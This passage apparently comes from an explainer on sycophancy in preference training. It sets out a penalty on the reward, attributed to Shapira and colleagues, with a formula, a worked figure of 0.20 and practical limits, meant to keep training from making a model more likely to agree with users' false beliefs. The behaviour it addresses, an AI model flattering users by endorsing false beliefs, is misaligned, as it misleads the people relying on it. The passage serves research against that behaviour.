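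Another option is to leave the labels alone and subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers and corrections. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.20, exactly the bonus that the labellers' bias gave to agreement, and the rate stays at 20%. The team did not test this penalty in training. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which of the user's beliefs are false, and labellers often find the second of these hard.
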